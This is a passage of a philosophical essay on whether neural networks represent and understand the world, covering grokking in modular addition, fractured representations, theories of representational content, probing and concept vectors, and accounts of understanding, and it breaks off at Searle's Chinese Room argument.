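X should resemble Y more than Z if the world drives convergence, and Z more than Y if design and data format drive it. Nobody can run this test cleanly on today's large models because their training data overlap too much. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which defends a form of convergence, acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable at that scale and that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure is an open problem.

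Networks don't always learn the same representations, even when their data and design are the same. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks with different training histories whose accuracy was matched to within 0.2 percentage points. Their activations still differed, and longer training didn't remove the difference.

### Whether one network has one map

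Agreement between networks also doesn't show that the structure inside each is unified. Park trained a network on all seven tasks, and its activations visibly formed a world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on them, mainly through one task at a time. If the network used the same map for every task, learning a city's location through one task should have let it use that city in the others. Training on angles helped across all the tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances.

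Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured when the network computes what should be one thing in several disconnected places, and entangled when things that should be independent interfere with each other.

The main example compares two networks that draw the same image. An open-ended search, which explores variations without aiming at a fixed target, found one of them. Gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error, trained the other to reproduce the image. When a single weight is varied, the first network's image tends to change in an orderly way, while the second's tends to distort. If the image were a face, a unified network might compute the shape of an eye once and use it twice, so that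 changing one weight would widen both eyes. A fractured network might draw each eye separately, and the same kind of change could bend one eye and smear the chin.

The example shows that a network can be disorderly inside even when its output is perfect. It is weaker evidence about networks that have to handle new inputs. Being able to reuse an eye does not help a network that draws only one image, so gradient descent did little to favor the tidier solution.

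### Arithmetic in pieces

Language models provide a case with many inputs. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, the philosopher David Freeborn describes a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, individual units respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

Two such rules could together add 37 and 48. One applies when the first number is between 36 and 39 and the second is between 46 and 49, and it makes answers from 82 to 88 more likely. The other applies when the final digits are 7 and 8, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Only 85 satisfies both. Neither rule is a general method of addition, and the first does not apply to 57 and 48. But the second holds for any numbers with those final digits, so even a patchwork of rules can contain some real structure.

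### A network that finds one rule

Networks can also find a single method. The standard example is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number m. On a clock face m is 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. Freeborn recounts experiments in which Power and colleagues (2022) and Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on some of the possible sums and tested them on the rest. The networks first memorised the training sums and did no better than chance on the others. Long after training accuracy had reached 100%, accuracy on the unseen sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this *grokking*.

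When Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internal computations, they found that it was adding numbers by combining rotations. On the clock, each hour is a turn of 30°. The number 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°, which makes 450°, or 90° after removing a full circle. That is the position of 3. A network can do this without handling angles directly, because the sine and cosine of each number are enough:

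cos(300° + 150°) = cos 300° cos 150° − sin 300° sin 150° = −0.433 + 0.433 = 0

sin(300° + 150°) = sin 300° cos 150° + cos 300° sin 150° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The direction with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°. The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(90° − 30°c). The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. Adding a second rotation, of 150° per hour, increases the margin, so that the right answer scores 2 in total and no other answer scores more than 1.

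The same method works for all 144 sums on the clock. A list of their answers would take about 516 bits, since each answer is one of twelve possibilities and log₂ 12 is about 3.58. The list grows quickly with m, while the method stays the same.

This example also shows that comparing neighbours can miss a shared method. Suppose one network uses only the 30° rotation and another only the 150° rotation. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4. In the second, they are 8 and 10. A comparison of the two nearest neighbours would give a score of 0, although both networks use the same method. Two networks could also have all the same neighbours but compute their answers quite differently, because the measure doesn't take the computation into account.

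Modular addition is also the network's source task. The network learned more than it needed to get its training examples right, since it could have memorised them, but no more than it needed to add any two numbers.

### Is patchwork the default?

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn argues that networks often have internal models good enough to count as understanding in a thin sense, but that this understanding is usually fragmented. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. His *conditionality thesis* explains why fragmentation should be the default:

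1. Patchwork is *available*. A large network can fit its data in many ways, including by handling different inputs separately.
2. Training *discovers* it first. Small adjustments can fix one group of inputs at a time, whereas a general rule requires many parts to fit together.
3. It is *stable*. Once a patchwork gets every training example right, the training objective gives the network no reason to replace it.

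A network therefore learns a unified structure only if something pushes it towards simple solutions and the domain has a simple rule that it can represent. In modular addition, the push came from *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which can favour a rotation over a memorised solution even when both fit the training data perfectly. Freeborn adds, more tentatively, that the form of the input may matter. The modular addition network received each number as a single symbol, while language models often receive numbers broken into pieces.

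The first step is well supported, since networks can memorise random labels. The second fits modular addition but not every case. In one of Park's networks, nearby cities first clustered together, and the map then formed as accuracy improved. A probe could read the coordinates slightly better even before the answers improved, so the map didn't replace a complete set of memorised answers. One reason may be that 5,075 cities form nearly 13 million pairs, which are hard to memorise. With enough varied examples, a general structure may be easier to find.

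Stability seems to me the weakest step as Freeborn states it, because a network that gives every right answer can usually still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. In neural collapse, for example, activations keep reorganising after training accuracy reaches 100%, though this needn't lead to a general rule. Language models also never predict text perfectly, so they always have room to improve. For them, a better explanation might be that arithmetic makes up so little of the text that a general method would barely reduce the loss.

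Freeborn also claims that without weight decay, the modular addition network would go on memorising indefinitely, which no finite experiment could establish. The contrast with language models does not isolate the effect of weight decay, because engineers commonly use it to train those models too, and the two kinds of network also differ in size, data and the way they receive numbers. A fairer test would be to train one network design on arithmetic and separately vary the weight decay, the form of the numbers and the share of other text.

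A simple rule in the domain is not enough by itself, since the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues predicted planets' motion well without arriving at Newton's law. That fits Freeborn's thesis, but the thesis could fit almost any result if researchers judged the pressure towards simplicity only after seeing whether a network was unified. To test it, they would need to measure that pressure beforehand.

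Freeborn also disagrees with Huh and colleagues about network size. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to favour simple solutions more strongly, while Freeborn thinks adding weights will only produce a larger patchwork. Researchers could test these predictions by repeating Park's experiment with networks of increasing size. If Huh and colleagues are right, a city learned through distances should become more usable in the other tasks as the networks grow.

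## When an internal state counts as representing the world

So far, "representation" has meant the activation pattern that an input produces. Philosophers use the word more strictly, for a state that is about something, as a road sign is about the bend ahead.

An internal state can correlate with something in the world without representing it. The width of a tree's rings correlates with rainfall, so a botanist can find a drought from 1850 in a stump, and a probe trained on photographs of stumps could probably find it too. But no part of the tree uses the rings as a record of rainfall, so they don't represent rainfall to the tree. Similarly, a network's activations can hold information that no later layer uses.

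Philosophers usually add two conditions. First, the system must use the state because of the information it carries. A dictionary holding a door open doesn't meet this condition, because it works by its weight and not by what is printed in it. Second, the state must be able to be wrong. A thin tree ring doesn't meet this condition, because if caterpillars caused it and a botanist blames drought, the mistake is in the botanist's inference and not in the ring.

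Poldrack gives the harder case of beta cells in the pancreas. They respond electrically to blood sugar, much as neurons respond to their inputs, yet few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way that brains represent the contents of thought. The body uses this response to trigger the release of insulin. Some diabetes drugs also make the cells release insulin when blood sugar is normal, which looks like an error. The usual conditions for representation may therefore cover cases that philosophers want to exclude, unless philosophers specify more fully what counts as use and error.

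### Three conditions for a network

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts these conditions to language networks. Roughly, part of a network represents a property Z in a task D when it meets three criteria:

1. *Information*: its activations carry information about Z.
2. *Use*: later parts of the network use that information to perform D.
3. *Misrepresentation*: its activations can be wrong about Z.

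Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and Z is whether the subject is plural. A probe tests whether the model's activations contain information about Z. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher can erase it from the activations. If the model was using it, it should then choose the wrong verb more often. A researcher can also change the activations until the probe's output is "singular" and check whether the model writes "is". The Othello interventions worked this way.

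But writing "is" shows that the state was wrong only if the state was supposed to track whether the subject is plural. Suppose it is active for "keys", "doors" and "news". It might represent plural subjects and be wrong about "news", or it might represent words ending in s and be right every time. If it is also active for "children", it can't simply represent words ending in s, but "plural, or the word 'news'" would still fit every response. Probes and interventions can't rule out that description, because they measure what a state responds to and what it does, not what it is supposed to respond to.

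Harding's criteria refer to a task, which can supply the missing standard. The model's task is to choose the right verb, and "news" takes "is", so a state that leads it to write "are" is wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that defining representation relative to a task makes it less useful for general explanations. It also drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which requires errors in a representation to explain a system's failures. But a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. For example, a rabbit's alarm state might be wrong nineteen times in twenty and still keep the rabbit alive.

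### What a frog's detector represents

In 1959, Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Frogs snap at both flies and black dots. The fibres might represent flies, in which case they misrepresent the dots, or they might represent small dark things, in which case they represent both accurately.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because "fly or black dot" always fits the detector's responses. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that any theory of representation has to explain how a state can have a definite content when other things also cause it. The dispute over whether transferable features reflect the world or the dataset is partly the same problem. A feature may respond to dogs and also to whatever accompanied dogs in the source photographs, and its responses to those photographs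 don't determine which it represents.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to settle the content:

- *Causal history.* Fred Dretske looks at what a state indicated when it came to control behaviour, provided that it came to control behaviour because it indicated this. In a pond, the frog's detector indicated both insects and small dark things. It indicated small dark things more reliably, which suggests that it isn't wrong about the dots.
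- *Biological function.* Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the state, and asks what had to be true for that part to do what evolution selected it for. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught food. The detector therefore represents food, and it is wrong about the dots.
- *Task function.* Nicholas Shea (2018) starts from an outcome that the system produces reliably and that evolution or learning has stabilised. The state represents whatever it has to correlate with to explain how the system achieves that outcome. The frog's outcome is catching food, so the dots are errors here too.

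### A unit that responds to photographs of dogs

Suppose a network trained to name animals has a unit that responds to photographs of dogs. The unit might represent dogs, but it might also represent fur with floppy ears, grass, or whatever the people who labelled the pictures called a dog.

On Dretske's account, what a unit represents depends on what it indicated when training gave it influence over the network's answers. If every dog in the training photographs had visible fur, a unit that responds to dogs indicated both dogs and fur. It probably indicated some pattern of pixels more reliably than either. This favours the view that features reflect the data, unless we have a reason to prefer a more distant cause, such as the dog, to the pixels.

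A history of successful use can give a state a function, so Millikan's account may apply to networks even though they have no ancestors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the relevant functions needn't depend on biological evolution alone. Later layers use the dog unit to produce a label, and training reinforced this use when the label matched the one in the dataset. If the labellers had routinely called wolves dogs, the unit would have succeeded by responding to wolves as well, and its content would be closer to "what the labellers called a dog" than to "dog".

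On Shea's account, what the unit represents depends on how it contributes to the network's success. Suppose the training set has 100 dogs, 90 of them on grass, and 100 cats, 10 of them on grass. A unit that detected only grass would give the right answer for 180 of the 200 pictures. Suppose our unit is right about 190, including 18 of the 20 pictures of dogs off grass and cats on it. Those 18 successes are explained by its correlation with dogs rather than with grass. If every dog had been on grass and every cat off it, both correlations would have explained the network's success equally well, and the training history would have given no reason to say that the unit represented one rather than the other.

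On all these accounts, content depends on a network's history, so a researcher can't determine it from the weights alone. If random numbers happened to produce a network with exactly the same weights as the trained one, it would transfer equally well and pass every probe and intervention the trained one passed. But on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, its dog unit would represent nothing, because it wouldn't have acquired its influence by indicating dogs or anything else.

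### Whether reuse changes what a unit represents

Suppose an engineer freezes this network and trains a readout to tell shaggy rugs from smooth ones. The readout succeeds by using the dog unit, which responds to shaggy rugs. Since the weights below the readout haven't changed, the unit responds to each picture exactly as it would have before. Transfer has revealed that the unit can respond when there is no dog in the picture.

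The readout also gives the unit a new use. On Millikan's account, the unit could now represent dogs to the old output layer and shagginess to the new readout. Shea's account allows the same, because the network now has a second task function. Dretske's seems to allow it too, since training gave the unit control over a new answer because of what it indicated about rugs. On each account, the unit gains a second content and keeps the first. The success on rugs therefore shows that the unit carried information about shagginess before the readout was added, but not that it represented shagginess then.

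This makes it difficult to argue from surplus information to representation. If the network didn't use some information for the source task, that information failed the use condition before transfer. It was like the rainfall record in a tree's rings, and the new readout is like a botanist who starts to read it. The case for representation during pretraining is therefore weakest for the features that most clearly go beyond the source task. It is stronger for features like the bed detectors in Zhou and colleagues' scene network, because the network used them to name scenes.

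Fine-tuning can change what a unit responds to as well as how the network uses it. In Szabó and colleagues' network, units that detected animal faces became detectors of human faces, so what they represent seems to have changed too.

### Whether trained networks qualify

Poldrack holds that the states of trained networks can qualify as representations in the philosophical sense because they respond reliably to features of the world, are organised in a way that reflects its structure, and help to explain how a network recognises objects. He also compares networks with brains, noting that networks trained only to name objects predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used such a network to design images that made particular neurons fire more than any available natural picture did.

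That comparison is good evidence that networks and monkeys compute similar features. But it shows that the network's features represent the world only if we assume that the monkey's do, so Poldrack's other arguments have to establish that both do. One of these arguments is about whether a state is *decouplable*, meaning that it can do its job at least sometimes when the thing it represents isn't there to cause it. Researchers have stimulated a mouse's visual cortex so that the mouse behaved as if it saw something that wasn't there. The Othello networks may meet this condition too, since they chose moves for boards that their input didn't describe.

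Poldrack also has an answer to the disjunction problem. A tiny change to a picture of a panda can make a network call it a gibbon. We know the network's exact training objective, which was to minimise errors in classifying objects, so we can say that it has misclassified the panda. Its "gibbon" state therefore doesn't represent "gibbons, or pandas altered in this way".

Using the training objective to decide what counts as an error works fairly well for the network's answers, but less well for the features that transfer. No one labelled the pictures for floppy ears, so the objective doesn't directly determine when a floppy-ear detector is wrong. In language models, the objective also sets a different standard, because predicting text well isn't the same as describing the world correctly. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with more claims about a flat earth may be doing exactly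 what its training rewarded. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024), Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that language models can acquire functions that involve the world, and that these functions set standards of correctness for what the models' states represent.

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that much of the disagreement comes from using "representation" in two senses. In the *functional* sense, a representation is a mechanism that affects behaviour or helps achieve a goal, and networks obviously have those. In the *relational* sense, a representation stands for a target, as a scale model stands for a bridge. A relational representation is *fine-grained* if most of its parts correspond to parts of the target, and *highly idealised* if few do.

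Duede accepts that networks are representations in the relational sense, because people interpret their inputs and outputs as facts about a target, such as someone's height and weight. But he finds no good reason to think that the layers in between are fine-grained representations of that target. He compares networks to highly idealised models, such as those physicists use to treat a fluid as points moving in discrete steps on a grid. These models can reproduce large-scale flow even though the grid is not part of the fluid.

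One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms. Its first layer grouped chemical elements by their position in the periodic table, and its developers concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede argues that they assumed what they needed to show. In Harding's terms, the grouping is evidence that the layer carries information about the elements, but not that the network uses it. The developers could test for use by moving an element's activations into another group and checking whether the predicted energies change as expected from chemistry.

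Duede also argues that each layer represents at most the layer before it, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, however much of the orchard remains visible. The same reasoning seems to imply that the visual cortex represents only the retina, since it also receives its information through earlier stages, and few people would accept that conclusion. His demand for evidence about the inner layers is more persuasive. The Othello interventions provide such evidence, but only for the small world of one board game.

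### Whether networks have human concepts

A network might represent something without having the concepts people use to describe it. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network could use the shape that defines a sweater, or cues that people also use, such as laces. It could also use a texture that predicts sweaters but that people ignore, or something peculiar to the dataset, such as the background.

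Freiesleben counts transfer as evidence that networks learn reliable and general concepts, since features peculiar to one dataset wouldn't work on other tasks. But this inference doesn't hold if the source and target datasets share the peculiarity, such as the snow in pictures of polar bears and arctic foxes. Even if they don't, transfer wouldn't show that the concepts are human ones, because the sweater texture might transfer too.

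For human concepts he relies on *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. A researcher trains a linear probe to separate pictures that show a concept, such as red, from pictures that don't. The direction the probe uses to separate them is the concept vector. The researcher then intervenes with a small shift along that vector and checks whether the network's predictions change. Using this method, researchers found that one network used red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women.

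Freiesleben also finds evidence against the view that networks learn human concepts. In the panda example, even if the altered fur looks like a gibbon's to the network, the animal's shape should outweigh it. The error suggests that the network hasn't learned which features matter most. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

He is more sceptical that single units store human concepts. He requires such a unit to be active when the concept applies and to play the concept's role in the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues (2017) scored units by dividing the area shared by a unit's active region and an object's outline by the total area they cover together. They counted a score of 0.04 as a match, which two regions of equal size reach if they share about 8% of their area. Even the best examples scored no more than 0.30, which requires equal regions to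 share 46%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units matched to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 8% on average. These figures are evidence against one unit per concept, but a network could still represent a concept across many units.

Räz objects that the methods require the user to supply or recognise the concept. If every basketball in a user's examples is orange, a "basketball" vector may be a vector for orange. Bau and colleagues' method matches units against a fixed list of concepts, so it can find only the best match on the list, even if the network uses something that isn't on it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised the same objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true, since all the available ones may be bad.

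Räz suggests looking for agreement between different methods, such as TCAV and images generated to activate a unit strongly. Agreement would help rule out errors that only one method makes. But people choose the examples for TCAV and interpret the generated images, so both methods could favour concepts that people already have. Räz still thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. For example, a network that identifies cats and dogs may use fur and paws for both. Such relations are part of what a concept means, beyond the things it applies to.

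*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) proposes a category between having concepts and merely fitting data. A *functional concept proxy* plays the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks, but not in every task outside it. Boge's evidence comes from Bau and colleagues (2018), who switched off units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures. Trees disappeared from the pictures, so in this task the units did what a concept of a tree would do.

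Other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a person would never learn to connect beds with smudges, and that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds are, then perhaps nothing is meaningful to it. He thinks the network has learned only which patterns of pixels occur together. The argument isn't decisive, because the smudges could come from how the network produces images. A painter whose brush sheds hairs leaves hairs in every picture of a bed, but her concept of a bed doesn't include them. The researchers also improved the pictures by switching off the units that made the smudges, which suggests that these units were at least partly separate from those that produced the objects.

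Boge also doubts that a network's features can acquire new links as a person's concepts do, because a network has a fixed set of connections and usually trains on one objective. A student who starts a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", but can later connect the idea to diabetes, antibiotics and much else. Transfer learning is an obvious counterexample, since it connects a network's old features to new tasks. But an engineer usually chooses the new task, attaches the readout and supplies the labels, whereas the student can notice for herself that something she learned about genes is relevant to diabetes.

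## The case that such networks understand to a degree

A network may represent part of the world without understanding it, but several philosophers argue that some networks do understand, at least to a degree. They start from what people look for when judging whether a person understands something, then ask how much of that networks have, without claiming that networks have minds.

### Three signs of understanding

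One of the proposals that Freeborn discusses comes from Tamir and Shech (2023), who draw three signs of understanding from what philosophers have written about people:

- *Performance.* The agent is reliable, meaning that it succeeds on further examples of the same task, and robust, meaning that it succeeds on a related new type of task.
- *Relevance.* It represents the information that matters to the task, and only that.
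- *Structure.* It organises this information compactly, in a way that stays useful when something changes.

Their example is a child learning to identify cats. A child who has only memorised the neighbourhood cats understands less than one who can identify a cat she has never seen. A child who can also identify cartoon cats and lions understands more still. The ability they call robustness is success at transfer, so on this view transfer is direct evidence of understanding.

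The emphasis on new cases comes from the philosopher Alison Hills (2016). A gardener might know that frost killed her tomatoes only because a neighbour told her. If she understands why they died, Hills would expect her to work out for herself what frost will do to her beans. A network that identifies a lion has shown less than this, because it gives an answer without inferring it from a reason. Tamir and Shech avoid the problem by considering only understanding shown in performing a task.

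Tamir and Shech take relevance and structure from Daniel Wilkenfeld. In 2013 he argued that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could modify slightly to draw useful conclusions. In 2019 he argued that one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He describes logic students who memorise a proof of 20 or 30 steps and are lost if they forget one, whereas he remembers a few rules and can rebuild the proof from them. The two accounts are rivals, but Tamir and Shech can use both because they treat these abilities as evidence of understanding, not as its definition.

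Suppose a city has 100 places, each joined by two-way streets to four others. One driver memorises a list of directions for each of the 9,900 possible trips. Another learns the city's structure as a map of its 200 streets. Both can make every trip, and neither has memorised anything irrelevant, such as the scenery. But if a street closes, the first driver can't make any trip whose directions use it, while the second can find another way. The taxi network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes falls somewhere between the two. It managed new trips, so it hadn't just memorised lists, but it rarely recovered from a detour.

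Tamir and Shech also suggest how to look for these signs in a network. Researchers can measure reliability by the error rate on new examples from the same source, and robustness by how little further training a new task needs. They can test for relevance by checking whether the activations keep what predicts the answer and discard nuisances such as lighting, and for structure by checking whether the representation is disentangled. In some networks trained on pictures of chairs, for example, changing one internal number changes the chair's size, and changing another changes the style of its legs.

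Some of these measures are less reliable than they seem. Pretraining on random labels can also speed up learning on a new task, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between disentanglement and learning from few examples. Tamir and Shech treat it as a sign of structure when a network's activations cluster by label. But in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the networks that clustered each class most tightly were among the worst at transfer, so a network can gain structure by this measure while losing robustness.

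### Relevant to which task?

Robustness and relevance can also conflict. If naming shapes determines what is relevant, Network A in the toy case represents exactly the relevant information, while Network B represents 2 extra bits about colour and size. Those bits make B seem to understand less, even though they make it more robust by letting it transfer to naming colours.

Tamir and Shech suggest that for pretrained networks, the requirement to keep "only the relevant information" might be relaxed to "mostly", and that there is plausibly a trade-off between keeping the minimum for one task and keeping enough for others. The relaxed requirement is easier for these networks to meet, but it doesn't specify how much surplus information is too much.

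One could instead judge relevance by a range of tasks, but the verdict on the same networks would then depend on which tasks are included. If the range consists of naming shapes and naming colours, A lacks relevant information and B has only 1 surplus bit, which is about size. If the range also includes naming sizes, B has no surplus.

A wider range also has problems. If it includes every question one could ask about a picture, everything in the pixels is relevant, and a program that copies its input passes the test. A researcher could also call information relevant only after finding a target task that uses it. A network whose activations encode an image file's compression level would then count as understanding more as soon as someone trained a readout to predict it.

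The standard should probably depend on what someone claims the network understands. In Tamir and Shech's example, the child understands how to identify cats, not cats themselves. For that kind of claim, the source task is the right standard, and surplus information doesn't help. If the claim is that a network understands cats, the standard should be a range of tasks about cats, such as judging their pose or predicting their movements. Researchers should choose these tasks before they see the transfer results. Information about pose would then support the claim, but information about the camera still wouldn't.

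### Concepts, facts and principles

Tamir and Shech's signs apply to any network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look more closely at the mechanisms inside one kind. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or instances are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

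*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. It requires a feature, usually a direction in the model's activations, that responds to all of them. The main example comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who used a second network to break down the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, few of them active at once. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

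*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts. Training fixes some of these connections, such as the weights that link a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for San Francisco. Others have to change as the model reads. The evidence for these changing connections is the Othello network, which updates its internal representation of the board with each move and uses it to predict the next move.

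*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a reusable computation. An example is the network that learned modular addition by combining rotations. Nanda and colleagues switched off the network's addition circuit at different points in training, and in a separate test switched off everything else. They found that the circuit had formed while the network was still getting most unseen sums wrong. Accuracy on those sums rose only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Testing only the network's answers partway through training would therefore have missed a rule it had already learned.

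Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's sophisticated mechanisms work in parallel with memorised text and simple heuristics, and that different mechanisms may handle different tasks, so they don't assign a whole model to one tier. The Othello network, for instance, seems to use simpler rules as well as its internal representation of the board. Success on a target task therefore doesn't show which kind of mechanism transferred. Beckmann and Queloz regard this mixture as a difference from human thought, but the difference may be one of degree, since people also combine rules with memorised answers when they multiply.

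They also distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from *fluid* understanding, which would mean finding a new principle while working on a problem. The addition circuit is an example of crystallised understanding. If a network needs fine-tuning before it can apply a new rule, its success is not evidence of fluid understanding.

### The jet stream objection

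Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, yet a suitable program could find the jet stream in the model's simulated winds. Few people would say the model understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello board is similar, and a probe can recover it even though the network doesn't represent it.

Those who say such networks understand to a degree give three replies. First, linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple form. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and in a two-dimensional plot they roughly reproduce the board's grid. Third, changing the stored board changes the moves the network predicts.

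The second reply is the weakest, as they partly recognise. They didn't test whether the network uses the grid, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. The third shows that the board is more than a by-product. But changing the simulated winds that make up a jet stream would also change the weather a climate model predicts. Either an intervention like this is enough for understanding, in which case climate models may understand jet streams after all, or the Othello network needs something a climate model lacks to count as understanding.

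### An adequate model of the target

Freeborn might be willing to accept the climate model, because he deliberately defines understanding in a way that doesn't depend on human psychology. He calls it *systematic understanding*. What an agent understands is a particular property of some target system, such as a planet's position. It does so to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
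2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links connect the model to the target. For a planet, these include the rule that turns a date into an input and the rule that turns an output into a position in the sky.
4. The agent can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn distinguishes tracking from memorising by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Suppose an astronomer has 10,000 recorded positions of 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits. If a formula takes 500 bits to write down and correcting its errors takes 3 bits per position, the total falls to 30,500 bits, so the formula has captured a pattern. Listing the positions would save nothing. But a shortcut, such as predicting a polar bear whenever there is snow, can also save bits because the rule is very short. Freeborn therefore also requires the predictions to stay roughly right when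 irrelevant features change, such as the background of a photograph.

The agent usually includes the network and the programs that prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs, provided that these programs are fixed in advance and run automatically. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards can provide evidence about the model, but it isn't part of the agent. So although network B contains information about colour from the start, neither B nor anything built from it understands colour, in this sense, until someone adds a readout that names colours.

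Freeborn is less strict about this in one of his own examples. He trained a small network to assign a number to each point in a region of space, with the zero-valued points forming the surface of a ring. The network's version of the surface had exactly one hole, as a ring does, although the training data gave only the values at separate points. He concludes that the system understands this property of the ring. But a separate program had to extract the surface and count its holes, and he treats this program as part of the agent in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is a tool, the agent doesn't work out the number of holes, so by his definition it doesn't understand this property. The network also didn't learn more than its task required, since we would expect any sufficiently accurate fit to the values to have the hole too.

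The ring is more useful as a reply to another objection Freeborn considers. Many networks compute functions made entirely of flat pieces, and the objection is that such networks only fit curves and can't capture the real structure of a curved world. Freeborn replies that a model needn't have the same mathematical form as its target. The network's ring, for example, has one hole even though it is made of flat facets.

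### An ellipse for Mars

The three accounts lead to different conclusions about a network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses. Freeborn trained two systems on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned curves that gave the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. The other adjusted the size, shape, timing and orientation of an ellipse around the Sun, and fixed equations converted this into positions in the sky. This second system found an orbital period of 687.05 days (the modern value is about 687) and an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093, and a circle has zero).

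By his definition, the second system understands where Mars will be and, more roughly, the shape of its orbit. The system contains nothing about gravity, but this doesn't reduce its understanding of the orbit, because gravity is a separate property.

The system would get a mixed result on Tamir and Shech's signs of understanding. It does well on relevance, because it keeps a few quantities instead of every observation, and on structure, because it stores the period and the eccentricity separately. Its robustness depends on the new task. For Jupiter, it would need only new values for the same quantities. But it couldn't predict forces, because it lacks the law of gravity, and this would count against it if the range of tasks included predicting forces.

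Beckmann and Queloz wrote their account for language models, but one can extend it to this case. The system represents where Mars is on each date, which resembles state-of-the-world understanding. It also derives every position from one compact rule, which resembles principled understanding. But Beckmann and Queloz describe principled understanding as something a model reaches by discovering a rule, whereas Freeborn supplied the rule here and training found only the numbers. The network of Liu and colleagues that received 100 earlier positions is a better candidate for principled understanding, since nobody built an ellipse into it. But the evidence that it represents an ellipse comes from probes, so it's not clear that the network used that representation.

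Freeborn himself raises the objection that the ellipse was built into the system. He replies that Kepler didn't search all possible curves either, and that the system's understanding is genuine but conditional on the assumptions built into it. He leaves open whether to credit the network or the larger system around it. The comparison with Kepler is only partly convincing, because Kepler had to give up combinations of circles before he arrived at the ellipse, while this system could only fit ellipses. It did discover that the orbit isn't a circle, since it was free to set the eccentricity to zero.

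### Whether the signs mean the same in a machine

Tamir and Shech consider the objection that networks succeed only at narrow tasks and fail when conditions differ from their training. They reply that they are offering a way to measure understanding, and don't claim that any existing network shows enough of the three signs to qualify. They also accept that the signs are only evidence of understanding. But the same signs may be weaker evidence in networks than in people. A child who can identify unfamiliar cats can probably do many other things that go with understanding cats, whereas a network may be able to do nothing else.

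Tamir and Shech accept that current networks don't have the mental activity of persons, which a critic might say understanding requires, but they think a comparison is still worthwhile. They imagine a gate that should open only for cats, operated by a person, a heat sensor or a trained network. A dog the size of a cat would open the sensor's gate but might not open the network's. Researchers could also look inside the network to see which details it ignores and how it separates cats from dogs. Tamir and Shech conclude that the network is closer than the sensor to the person's understanding.

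One thing can be closer to a standard than another and still not meet it at all, so the comparison doesn't show that the network understands anything. But Tamir and Shech also argue that requiring a mind from the outset risks begging the question, because the ability to understand may be part of what makes something a mind. If so, we would need a way to look for understanding in a machine before we knew whether it had a mind.

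## The case that representing the world is not understanding it

Many who deny that networks understand could accept every probe and intervention result described so far. They hold that understanding takes more than an accurate internal representation, though they disagree about what else it takes. Six arguments for this view recur, and experiments could help answer some of them much more than others.

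### Following rules without understanding

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined that he was alone in a room with a set of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. By matching the shapes of the characters against the instructions, he works out which characters to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand any of them. The argument is:

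1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

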